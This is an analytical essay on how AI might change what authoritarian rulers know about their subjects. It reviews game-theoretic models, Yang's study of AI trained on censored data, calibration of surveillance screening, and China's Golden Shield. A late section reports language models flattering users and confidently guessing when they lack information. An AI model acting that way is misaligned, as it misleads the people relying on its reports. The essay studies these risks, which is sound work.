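Wheeler gives an example from the economist Martin Osborne that can be told as a story about a port. A harbour master stores cargo in one of two warehouses, and neither the ruler nor the merchants know which. The ruler can charge a toll worth 2 to him, or raid one warehouse, which brings in 3 if he picks the right one and nothing if he doesn't. A raid is worth 1.5 on average, so he charges the toll. The merchants expect this, use the port and earn 2.

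Then the ruler hires an informer, and the merchants find out. He would now always raid the right warehouse and leave them with nothing, so they take most of their trade elsewhere, where they earn 1. If a tenth of the trade remains, the ruler raids it and gets 0.3 where he used to get 2. Both sides have lost, and the ruler would be better off if he could prove he had no informer. If he had kept the informer secret, he would have collected 3 and the merchants nothing, at least until they noticed.

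Whether information helps or harms depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, more information can't hurt the side that gets it, and so it can't help the other side. At the opposite extreme, *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and Scarsini, 2003) identifies a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. Rulers and subjects are usually somewhere between these extremes.

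### The dictator's dilemma

Subjects can also react by hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran wrote about *preference falsification*, which means stating in public a view one does not hold, usually from fear. In 1998 Ronald Wintrobe described the problem this creates for dictators, known as the *dictator's dilemma*. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so the more powerful he is, the less he knows about their real opinions and the more reason he has to fear them.

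*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. In December 1989, party officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest, and he stepped onto a balcony to condemn unrest elsewhere in the country. The crowd jeered. Video of the event shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

They then turn Wintrobe's argument into a game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler is popular with probability *p*. Neither side can observe his popularity directly, but both see how the public behaves. If he is popular, people show support. If he is unpopular, they hide their discontent with probability *q* and show it otherwise. *q* is higher in more repressive states.

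The ruler next decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which would guarantee that he stays in power. Power is worth 1 to him, but paying for the operation reduces this to *π*, which is also higher in a more repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, at a cost *k*. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised, and success is worth 1 to the opposition. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that *p* is less than 1 − *k*, so the opposition would challenge a ruler who had not mobilised if it had no further evidence about his popularity.

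If people show discontent, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilises. The harder case is a public that seems content. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that he really is popular:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

This probability falls as people hide discontent more often. The opposition will challenge an unprotected ruler if the probability is below 1 − *k*. A ruler who expects a challenge will still leave his forces in barracks if the probability is at least *π*, because relying on his popularity is then worth at least as much to him as paying for protection.

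The outcome depends on how repressive the state is. Under mild repression, people rarely hide their views, so the opposition believes a show of support and the ruler has no need to mobilise. Under heavy repression, cheering is weak evidence of support and mobilising is easy, so he cracks down whether or not there is a threat. Under moderate repression, the ruler can end up betting that the support is real while the opposition bets that it isn't. He doesn't mobilise, the opposition challenges him, and he falls if he is unpopular. This can happen only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place. Gehlbach and colleagues see Ceauşescu's fall as an example.

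This report extends the original model to a case it doesn't cover, in which everyone learns the ruler's true popularity. With *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, the public seems content 70% of the time. When it does, the ruler is popular with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, which is below the 80% that would deter the opposition.

If *π* is 0.6, the ruler slightly prefers the safety of a crackdown to a 57% chance of surviving without one, so he always cracks down. If his popularity were public, he would crack down only when he was unpopular, which is 60% of the time. If *π* is 0.5, he prefers to risk not cracking down when he sees no discontent. He cracks down the 30% of the time when discontent is visible, and he falls the 30% of the time when people hide it. If his popularity were public, he would crack down 60% of the time and never fall.

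The table adds a milder regime, where people hide discontent only a tenth of the time and mobilising is expensive.

| Regime | Crackdowns, popularity uncertain | Crackdowns, popularity public | Falls, popularity uncertain | Falls, popularity public | Ruler's payoff, uncertain → public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (*q* = 0.1, *π* = 0.3) | 54% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Moderate (*q* = 0.5, *π* = 0.5) | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0.55 → 0.70 |
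| Harsh (*q* = 0.5, *π* = 0.6) | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

In the harsh regime, public knowledge prevents crackdowns on people who supported the ruler all along. Those crackdowns were harm by mistake, since he didn't need protection from his supporters. In the moderate regime, public knowledge doubles the number of crackdowns and keeps in power every unpopular ruler who would otherwise have fallen. The value of mobilising differs by only 0.1 between these two regimes, and the ruler gains about as much in each. In the mild regime he is worse off, because the opposition learns of discontent that people had hidden, and he has to carry out a crackdown he would otherwise have avoided.

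A confidential report from an AI would work differently, because the opposition would have to guess what the ruler knew from what he did. If unpopular rulers always mobilised, leaving the troops in barracks would signal that a ruler was popular, so an unpopular ruler could save money by bluffing and leaving them there too. But if unpopular rulers always bluffed, the opposition would challenge them. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with fixed probabilities.

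With the numbers for the moderate and harsh regimes, an unpopular ruler whose public seems content mobilises two times in three. Overall he cracks down 50% of the time, and he falls 5% of the time in the moderate regime and 4% in the harsh one. Private knowledge therefore changes the frequency of crackdowns in the same direction as public knowledge in each regime, and an unpopular ruler still has some chance of falling. In the mild regime a private report changes nothing, since the opposition already believes the show of support.

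Gehlbach and colleagues studied a ruler who can release information selectively by holding an election that he partly rigs. He does best if he always wins when he is popular and sometimes wins when he isn't. With the same *p*, *q* and *k*, he would rig the election so that he wins one time in three when unpopular. A victory then leaves the opposition 80% sure that he is popular, which is just enough to keep it at home. In both the moderate and the harsh regime, he would rather hold this election than mobilise against a public that seems content. He cracks down only when discontent is visible, 30% of the time, and he loses power 20% of the time.

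The ruler can also choose how repressive to be. In the basic model, his expected payoff drops sharply once he is so repressive that the opposition stops believing shows of support. A ruler who can't build a much stronger apparatus does best to stop just short of that point. Elections soften the drop, so a ruler who finds repression neither very easy nor very hard to build will choose more of it. If repression is easy to build, elections can lead him to choose less, because he can rely on them and settle for a moderately repressive state.

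The figures in the table hold the level of repression fixed, but the ruler chooses that level. If his popularity were public whatever he did, repression would no longer reduce what he knows about it. His expected payoff would be *p* + (1 − *p*)*π*, which only rises as the state becomes more repressive, so he would build the most repressive state he could, at least in a model that ignores the cost of building it. Wintrobe's dilemma can harm subjects by making a frightened ruler crack down on people who support him, but it also gives some rulers a reason not to frighten people too much.

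### Stopping opponents before they organise

The opposition in that game already exists and only has to decide whether to act. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, studied an earlier stage, when a government tries to stop opponents from organising, which they call *preventive repression*. It includes reading messages, tracking phones and identifying likely leaders before any protest takes place. The same technology can help both sides, since dissidents can find one another by phone and the police can use those phones to find them.

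In this model, a government decides how much effort to put into prevention, and at the same time an opposition decides how much to put into dissent. The government falls only if prevention fails and the dissent then succeeds. Better technology makes additional effort easier for both.

When the government expects more dissent, it puts more effort into prevention because prevention becomes more valuable, so dissent and prevention are *strategic complements* for the government. They are *strategic substitutes* for the opposition, which does less when it expects more prevention because its work is more likely to fail.

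Technology that makes it easier both to organise dissent and to prevent it therefore leads the government to do more prevention, because prevention is easier and because the government expects the opposition to find organising easier too. Dissent could rise or fall, because organising is easier but the police are more active. Dragu and Lupu proved that, under their assumptions, prevention always rises, and so does the chance that the government stifles the opposition at the start. The overall chance that the government loses power can increase or decrease.

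In a simple version with invented numbers, each side's effort equals its chance of success, and an effort of *x* costs *x*². The government then sets prevention at 20% and the opposition sets dissent at 40%, so the government falls 32% of the time (80% of 40%). If technology halves both sides' costs, prevention rises to 50%, and the government falls only 25% of the time even though dissent also rises to 50%.

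If technology halves only the opposition's costs, the government falls more often (44% of the time), but prevention still rises from 20% to 33%. Dragu and Lupu also proved this more generally. They conclude that a government would want to block any technology that helped only dissidents. Some tools may help one side more than the other, at least for a while. Dragu and Lupu suggest that a new messaging app might mainly help dissidents, while facial recognition mainly helps governments.

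They also argue that visible violence could decline because a government had become better at repression. If surveillance prevents protests, police have fewer occasions to shoot protesters. A researcher who looked only at protests that took place would miss the prevented ones and underestimate how much technology helps governments.

The model concerns the cost of repression more than the ruler's beliefs, but the two overlap because an AI that can identify organisers from their messages makes prevention cheaper by supplying information. The model also assumes that the opposition always responds to more prevention with less dissent, which is more doubtful.

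Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that knows too little to be sure whether to repress. It learns from surveillance about dissidents and about how good or bad the status quo is. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But surveillance can also encourage dissent if citizens have access to public information. Some activism is meant to draw the government's attention to a problem, and people have more reason to try it if they know the government is watching.

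Surveillance also gives citizens a chance to coordinate, and their coordination distorts what the government learns. If thirty villagers agree to complain about a well, an official can't treat their complaints as thirty independent reports. In Nandong's model, this distortion lowers the expected level of repression. The effect of better surveillance technology depends on how much repression citizens expect. Dockers may write more messages if they think the ruler reads them to find out why they are angry, but they will write fewer if they expect arrests.

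People also differ in how much risk they will accept, so two populations under the same surveillance may behave differently. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), individuals weigh the danger of saying what they think against what they lose by keeping quiet. Nautilus reported that in this model self-censorship grows with surveillance, but populations more willing to risk punishment keep dissenting for longer, and the authorities often struggle to suppress the dissent completely.

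### Rulers who prefer worse advice

In all these models, a ruler would take information if he could get it. In practice, he gets much of it from people with their own interests, and he may have good reason to choose people who know less.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) models a ruler who is sometimes in danger and relies on an adviser to tell him when. An expensive defence will save him if he is in danger. The adviser can betray him by saying he is safe, hoping for a reward from whoever takes over. A competent adviser is more dangerous as a traitor because he knows when betrayal will work.

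Suppose the ruler is in danger half the time. A loyal adviser earns 1, and one whose betrayal fails loses 4. A perfectly informed adviser who sees danger knows that the ruler will fall without the defence, so he will betray the ruler for any reward above 1. An adviser who can't tell danger from safety, and raises the alarm every time, has only an even chance of a successful betrayal, so he needs a reward above 6. The ruler can secure loyalty by hiring the uninformed adviser, but he will then pay for a defence every time and need it only half the time.

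A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but his successor is more likely to repress him in turn, so he has more to fear from losing power. He therefore chooses more loyal and less competent advisers, and his decisions get worse. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation of disasters such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. According to Gehlbach, an earlier paper by Egorov and Sonin was the first to model the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

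Some evidence from outside the model supports the theory. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, cite a study of China's Cultural Revolution which found that Mao was most likely to purge the most competent members of the elite. They also point out that economies have tended to do worse under dictators with long tenures, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's stationary bandit. However, another study they cite found that the Chinese Communist Party later avoided the trap by rotating and promoting officials within the party, so a repressive state need not be badly informed.

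An AI could loosen this trade-off, because a program has no career to advance under the next ruler. If its advice is accurate, a ruler could have competence without the usual risk of betrayal. Such advice might have prevented some ruinous wars. It would also help him recognise when he was vulnerable, so subjects hoping to exploit those moments might lose their chance. Some risk of betrayal would remain, because the people who build and run the system could tamper with it.

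Egorov and Sonin describe a similar choice between sources of news. A free press informs a ruler about what is going wrong, but it also informs his subjects. Secret services and digital surveillance can inform him privately, but if he depends on a secret service, he has to share power and money with it. In a model they developed with Sergei Guriev, rulers without oil allow a freer press because they need to know whether their bureaucrats are doing their jobs, while oil-rich rulers have less need to know. As the model predicts, dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, and this pattern disappears among democracies.

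If a poor ruler can use AI to check on his bureaucrats privately, he might have less reason to tolerate journalists, just as oil gives a rich ruler less reason to. His officials might then steal less and run better clinics, but his subjects would lose a source of information they had shared with him.

### What the models leave out

Most rulers in these models have few choices. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler can only choose whether to mobilise. He can't raise wages or repair the wells. A ruler who learns why people are angry might do one of these things, which would make better information look less harmful than it does in the moderate regime. He might also cut spending he no longer needs to keep people quiet, as in Xu's theory that information lets rulers replace welfare with arrests.

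The model also leaves out the size of a crackdown. The harsh regime's ruler goes from cracking down every time to 60% of the time, but arresting 12 dockers counts the same as arresting 400. A ruler with good files could make each operation smaller, so counting crackdowns may understate what his subjects gain. But smaller operations also take fewer resources, which means a higher *π* in the model, and a ruler who had been willing to gamble on his popularity may stop gambling.

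A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders. Gehlbach and colleagues mention research on the "punisher's dilemma", in which a ruler facing a greater threat has to pay the people who carry out repression more, and may be unable to pay them enough. Their own model includes this in a fixed cost of mobilising. If AI did part of the work, the ruler would need fewer people who could refuse, and that could change his behaviour even if he learned nothing new.

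Talgatova (2024), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviewed the research and argued that censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression form integrated systems, so researchers should study them together. Most models isolate one or two of them. Egorov and Sonin describe an exception in which a ruler represses the most sceptical citizens and then feeds everyone else more propaganda, because he no longer has to keep it believable to the sceptics. A ruler who could identify the sceptics would find both steps easier. Egorov and Sonin also warn against treating a two-player game as a description of a real dictatorship, where factions, parties and personal networks matter too.

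The models also assume that a ruler knows how reliable his information is. Savage's guarantee depends on this assumption, but AI systems make prediction errors that a ruler may not recognise. If the richer ruler in the harvest example completely trusts a forecast that is no better than a coin toss, he imposes the levy half the time, in good and bad years alike. His average payoff falls from 2 to 1, and his subjects lose 13 on average, compared with nothing if he had no forecast and 1 if he had an accurate one.

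## Whether AI gives rulers accurate information

Both answers to the main question assume that a ruler who uses AI knows more than he otherwise would. He might not, because much of what he wants to know is in the heads of people who are afraid of him. An AI can learn what they think only from what they say and do.

### Training AI on frightened people

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang describes how the dictator's dilemma also affects AI. When people hide their views, their posts contain less useful information, and AI trained on them performs worse. Yang calls this the *authoritarian data problem*.

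Yang tested the idea on censorship in China. He started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and obtained the model that a Chinese social media company uses to score how politically sensitive a post is (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). The posts came from the start of the Covid pandemic. Companies did not yet have to censor this material, so Yang could treat it as a record of what people really thought (Pluralistic, *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*).

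Yang simulated repression instead of comparing more and less repressive places. He used the company's model to identify posts the authorities would object to. This let him vary how often people censored themselves or falsified their views, and measure how well an AI trained on the resulting data performed.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when a ruler most needs to know what people think. In the crisis, people stopped hiding their anger and wrote things the AI had rarely encountered in quieter times.

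Collecting more posts of the same kind hardly helped. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 people are angry about a lockdown, and 95 of them keep quiet. A ruler who collects ten times as many posts will find 50 complaints instead of five, but he will still miss 95% of the angry people.

Chinese-language Twitter posts, which Chinese officials couldn't delete, made the AI considerably more accurate. Yang (2024) warns in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that open debate in democracies could help autocrats censor in this way. According to Pluralistic, however, the AI was still far less accurate than one trained on uncensored, honest posts.

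Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that human censors still decide ambiguous cases because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign sites, and foreigners paid to write sensitive posts don't know the slang. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't give the censors examples of the code.

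The experiment is good evidence that fear can spoil an AI's training data, but weaker evidence about how much a real ruler loses. The people who wrote the pandemic posts had lived with censorship for years and may already have been holding back, and the results depend on Yang's assumptions about who would keep quiet.

Rulers also have sources other than public posts. Chu and colleagues found that advances in AI and communications technology over the previous decade had held back democracy in many countries (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2025, *Why does AI hinder democratization?*). They think this is because rulers are more likely than civil society groups to have administrative data to use with the technology. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which a state uses data from its surveillance to improve its surveillance AI.

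Phone locations and bank transfers are harder to falsify than opinions. A docker organising a strike can praise the ruler online, but he still has to meet the other organisers. He can leave his phone at home, though that makes organising slower. The authoritarian data problem therefore probably affects a ruler's knowledge of why people are angry more than his knowledge of who meets whom. This is bad for the dockers, because the ruler can use knowledge of who meets whom to arrest them, but he needs to know why they are angry to settle their grievances.

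### Errors that feed on themselves

Before Yang's study, *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could make autocrats more deluded. Democracies learn whether their policies are working from voters, journalists and opposition parties. Autocracies discourage all three and rely more on statistics, which officials manipulate because their careers depend on the numbers.

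China's campaign against rural poverty is one example. President Xi Jinping called it a victory for big data and AI, but later acknowledged flaws. In some of the cases he acknowledged, officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and the villagers then became poor again. An AI trained on those figures would have learned that moving people into apartments ends poverty.

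The errors can also grow. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police dislike the people in one of them and have made 60 arrests there and 40 in the other. A program that learns from arrest records recommends sending all the extra officers to the district with 60 arrests. The officers make more arrests there, so the next year's records seem to confirm the recommendation.

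Pluralistic describes a test with a similar result. Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave drug arrest records from Oakland, California, to PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. It recommended sending police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data showed drug use all over the city. When they simulated the arrests that would follow and added them to the data, the program made the same recommendation with more confidence.

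An independent survey revealed the error in Oakland. Farrell and colleagues expect autocracies to have fewer such checks, and fewer people willing to mention a problem. But Farrell notes that autocrats do run opinion polls that only officials see and set up systems for receiving petitions. China's censors also used to remove complaints more slowly than one might expect, perhaps because the leadership learned from the complaints. Automatic removal would make complaints less useful to the leadership.

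Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". They give a reason to expect delusion but no estimate of how common it will be. If they are right, AI will not improve some rulers' information or reasoning, but those rulers would still be dangerous. For example, people in the first district would go to prison because the program was wrong. Farrell and colleagues agree with the optimists that rulers do great harm by mistake, but expect AI to cause more of these mistakes.

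### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" that would remain even with honest data. A program that looks for future troublemakers estimates how risky each person is, and someone has to decide what level of risk calls for action. If the threshold is low, the police will act against more innocent people, which may cause a backlash, but if it is high, they will miss more real threats.

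The problem is especially severe because serious opponents are rare. In their example, a program that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it flags all or nearly all of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

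Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if accuracy stays the same. The number of false alarms is proportional to the error rate, so a program that makes a hundredth as many errors produces a hundredth as many false alarms. A second check can achieve the same reduction if its errors are independent of the first program's.

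| Screening of a million people | Threats flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Three independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Police states already use second checks on AI output. Law cites an analysis of leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports, in which AI flags suspicious users and human analysts review the alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human review is slow, but if each file takes an hour, five analysts could review 10,000 files in about a year, and five is a small staff for a city of a million people.

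Making the two checks independent is harder. If the program flags people for visiting a certain café, and the analyst also considers the café suspicious, the second check will clear few of them. If it clears only half, 5,000 innocent people remain on the list. There is also no evidence that a program can predict dissent with 99.99% accuracy, and some future organisers don't yet know that they will organise anything.

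Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons why better AI won't solve the problem, both stronger than the arithmetic one. First, people change their behaviour once they learn what the program detects. They invent new slang or stop carrying phones, so a model trained on last month's habits goes out of date. Second, officials distort the data.

They accept that AI can identify someone the police already suspect, but say that picking dangerous strangers out of a whole population is a different kind of task. The difference seems to be largely one of degree. Of the 5,000 dockers, 12 are organising the strike. A program with 99% accuracy would flag those 12 and about 50 others. If the ruler would otherwise have locked up 400 people, using even this crude program spares most of them. But if he would otherwise have raised wages, he now imprisons about 62 people, 50 of whom had nothing to do with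 the strike.

### Rulers who tolerate false arrests

False alarms restrain a ruler only if they harm his own interests. Suppose he would accept up to 100 wrongful arrests to catch one real threat. In the city of a million, he would make about 1,000 wrongful arrests per threat with the 99% program, so he doesn't use it. With the 99.99% program he would make only ten per threat, so he uses it and arrests 100 innocent people along with the ten threats. A more ruthless ruler, who would accept 5,000 wrongful arrests per threat, would use either program, so better AI would reduce his wrongful arrests from 10,000 to 100.

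Greater accuracy therefore protects innocent people from the worst rulers but puts them at greater risk from more cautious ones. It also harms the ten real opponents under the cautious ruler, but makes almost no difference to them under the ruthless one.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false arrests harm even a callous ruler, because they create grievances and lead people to think obedience won't keep them safe. The second effect is weaker than it sounds, because obedience is still much safer than opposition. Under the 99% program, an opponent is almost certain to be on the list, while an obedient citizen has a 1% chance of being on it.

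The grievances that false alarms create matter more, at least where the victims or their friends can cause trouble for the state. Where they can't, a state can carry on for years despite many false alarms. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* lists the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which combines phone tracking, biometric data and risk scores, among the forms of control that are working as intended.

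Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence of backlash is China's Health Code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. The colour could determine whether people were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

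In November 2022, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban. On December 7, the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people rebel and then abruptly loosens it.

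The episode shows that public anger can force a powerful regime to retreat, and that surveillance designed to track individuals may not stop a crowd. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The officials in Henan used the app to stop people they had chosen to stop; they hadn't mistaken healthy people for sick ones. Lockdowns would also have angered people even if every code had been medically correct.

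An inaccurate system can still frighten people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe that AI monitors everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching, so the ruler gets obedience without information. Protest fell in parts of China after the police bought AI cameras, but the cameras could have reduced it either by identifying people or by scaring them. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such fear fades once people see the system fail, as many Iranian women did when they defied cameras meant to enforce the dress code.

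### What a ruler learns about his own officials

A ruler also depends on officials who may disagree with him. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking documents or refusing to cooperate, because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. But governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records from systems that used to be separate. Leaders can therefore identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

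Suppose a police clerk warns twelve dockers' organisers the night before their arrests. He opened their file without a reason, phoned a number near the docks and left work early. None of these facts would give him away on its own, but a program that had all of them might identify him. The organisers would then lose a protection they may not have known they had.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein lists help with disloyal subordinates among the advantages AI offers autocrats. Some officials seem to expect a similar effect. In *I wonder how AI will change authoritarian governance and development*, Cheng (2025) reports preliminary findings from focus groups in which many local officials in China worried that AI would reduce their discretion and influence.

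However, these officials also produce much of the data. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials may hide incidents when superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when superiors demand vigilance. Companies overstate the reliability of the surveillance systems they sell. The program then turns bad figures into a precise-looking score, which a leader may trust more than he would have trusted the officials.

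Nagawa's claim and this one can both be true, because officials have more control over the reports they write than over the traces they leave. A ruler could become much better at catching the clerk without becoming any better at finding out how many people are hungry.

He could also learn more about hunger by comparing his officials' reports with evidence they don't control. A governor who invents a good harvest would also have to fake satellite images of the fields and records of the grain that left by rail. In the famine described at the start, such a comparison could have saved the province. But some officials falsely report a poor harvest so that farmers can keep more grain. The same comparison would expose those officials, and the ruler would take the grain.

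If the ruler punishes the officials he catches, the others could also become more careful about what they record, and he would then face the dictator's dilemma inside his own government.

### Whether language models solve the problem

The AI in Yang's experiment had a narrow task and learned mostly from Chinese posts. Today's large language models are trained on text from around the world, which already includes much of the outside data Yang had to add. A ruler can ask one how famines start or how a foreign public might react to an invasion, and his subjects' silence will have little effect on the answer.

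A ruler's own propaganda might still affect the answers he gets from AI, even from a foreign model. Ahmed (2025) looked for 326 Chinese government and state-media domains in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers use, and found material from 325 of them. Waight and Yang (2026) show that a state can influence AI systems it doesn't regulate, because the media it coordinates end up in their training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A Chinese leader who consults an American model in his own language may therefore hear some of his own propaganda from an apparently independent source. Farrell and colleagues feared this kind of loop.

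Deliberate censorship adds to the problem. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models, more than 100 times. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while no American model exceeded 10%. The Chinese models also censored their answers in English, which suggests that their developers added restrictions on purpose.

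A ruler can avoid those restrictions himself. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found methods that work well for getting censored models to reveal what they suppress, and a government could order an unrestricted version. But if his officials use the public version to write their reports, those reports may still leave out what it suppresses.

Even an unrestricted model has no data on what the dockers said to one another last night. It may be better than older programs at decoding their puns, but they can invent new ones. The China scholars Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, described this as a game of cat and mouse. It is still unclear whether language models help regimes process information more efficiently.

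### Flattery and guessing

A model that has the right information may still tell a ruler what he wants to hear. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with a story from the court of China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor Zhao Gao, who was planning a revolt, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet and some agreed with the chancellor. Zhao Gao later had those who had said "deer" prosecuted, and after that nobody dared contradict him.

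Niu argues that a common method of training language models has a similar effect. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer agreement to correction, the model learns to agree. Niu cites research from 2023 in which models agreed with users' stated opinions even when these were wrong.

The comparison is imperfect, because the emperor could see that the animal was a deer. His officials lied because they were afraid of the chancellor, not to please the emperor. The story better illustrates the danger that the people who train a ruler's AI could control what he hears.

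Occasional flattery from an AI may be enough to mislead even a careful person. Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling* summarises simulations by Chandra and colleagues at MIT, in which a user states a belief, the AI affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and states it again more strongly. Even simulated users who reasoned perfectly from the evidence fell into extreme false beliefs significantly more often when the AI flattered them 10% of the time. Marcus' *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* discusses Princeton research that also found flattery can produce beliefs far from reality.

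This evidence is about chatbot users in general, and rulers may be more vulnerable to flattery. Unlike an ordinary user, a ruler can have a model retrained because it disagreed with him, and the engineers who work for him know it. On the other hand, he can afford several models from different companies, and he has more to lose than most people from believing something false. Many rulers will prefer flattery, but one who wants the truth can probably get less flattering advice from AI than from his court.

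A model can also mislead a ruler by guessing when it lacks the information to answer. Suppose he asks two models the same 100 questions, and neither has the information to answer any of them. One guesses wrongly on 60 and answers "I don't know" to the rest, while the other guesses wrongly on only five.

The first model may still be better at most other tasks, so a ruler who chooses an adviser by its general ability could end up with one that often bluffs. He can test for bluffing by asking questions whose answers he already knows. That test doesn't work for an estimate of how many dockers secretly support a strike, because he won't know the true number unless they walk out.

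## Statistical studies of states that learned more about their citizens

Even patchy information can change how a ruler governs. Before today's AI existed, several states learned much more about their citizens, and did so earlier or more thoroughly in some places than in others. Researchers have compared those places, and the strength of their evidence depends largely on how well each comparison rules out other causes.

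### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) sets out a theory that fits the dockers closely. A dictatorship's opponents include moderates, whom it can satisfy with fairly inexpensive benefits, and radicals, who are cheaper to imprison than to win over. A successful protest needs both groups. A ruler who can't tell them apart relies on *co-optation*, buying acquiescence with benefits such as welfare and clinics, which he has to offer to everyone. If he can identify the radicals, he can use *targeted repression*, coercion aimed at particular people, and he then has less reason to keep the moderates happy.

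Suppose that a raise for all 5,000 dockers would cost 500,000, and that each arrest costs 5,000. If only one arrest in 50 catches an organiser, catching all twelve takes 600 arrests and costs 3 million, so the ruler raises wages. With perfect files, he needs only twelve arrests, which cost 60,000, so he makes the arrests instead. Arrests become cheaper than the raise once about one in eight catches an organiser. An error-prone program of the kind Anastasopoulos and Lian describe could therefore be accurate enough for the ruler to choose arrests over the raise.

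Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project. Its first phase built population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

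The data cover about 2,860 counties and city districts. The average county has about 500,000 residents, and its government pays for both local policing and local welfare. Xu's main method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes over time in counties with and without the system. If police spending rose from 20 million to 30 million yuan in counties with the system, and from 20 million to 27 million in the others, Xu would attribute 3 million of the increase to the system. This estimate is correct only if spending would have risen equally in both groups without the system.

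The spending data run from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had finished the first phase by 2005, and Xu treats the other 280 as finishing later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than a comparison with counties in the later ones predicts. A method that accounts for each county's spending the year before gives 3.6%. Xu treats these two figures as upper and lower limits. A third method, which weights the comparison counties so that their earlier trends match those of the early counties, gives 6.9%.

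This test has only one starting date and two years of data after it. Xu also identified the early prefectures from awards the ministry gave police bureaus for excellent work on the project. An ambitious bureau might both finish early and win a bigger budget, in which case the databases would not have caused the rise in spending.

The test of arrests is stronger, because the cameras arrived in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. About 660 counties and districts, spread fairly evenly across China's provinces, took part in the pilot. Past political arrests didn't predict which places the authorities chose. Xu counted 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. Most were for offences such as forming associations, speaking out or spreading information.

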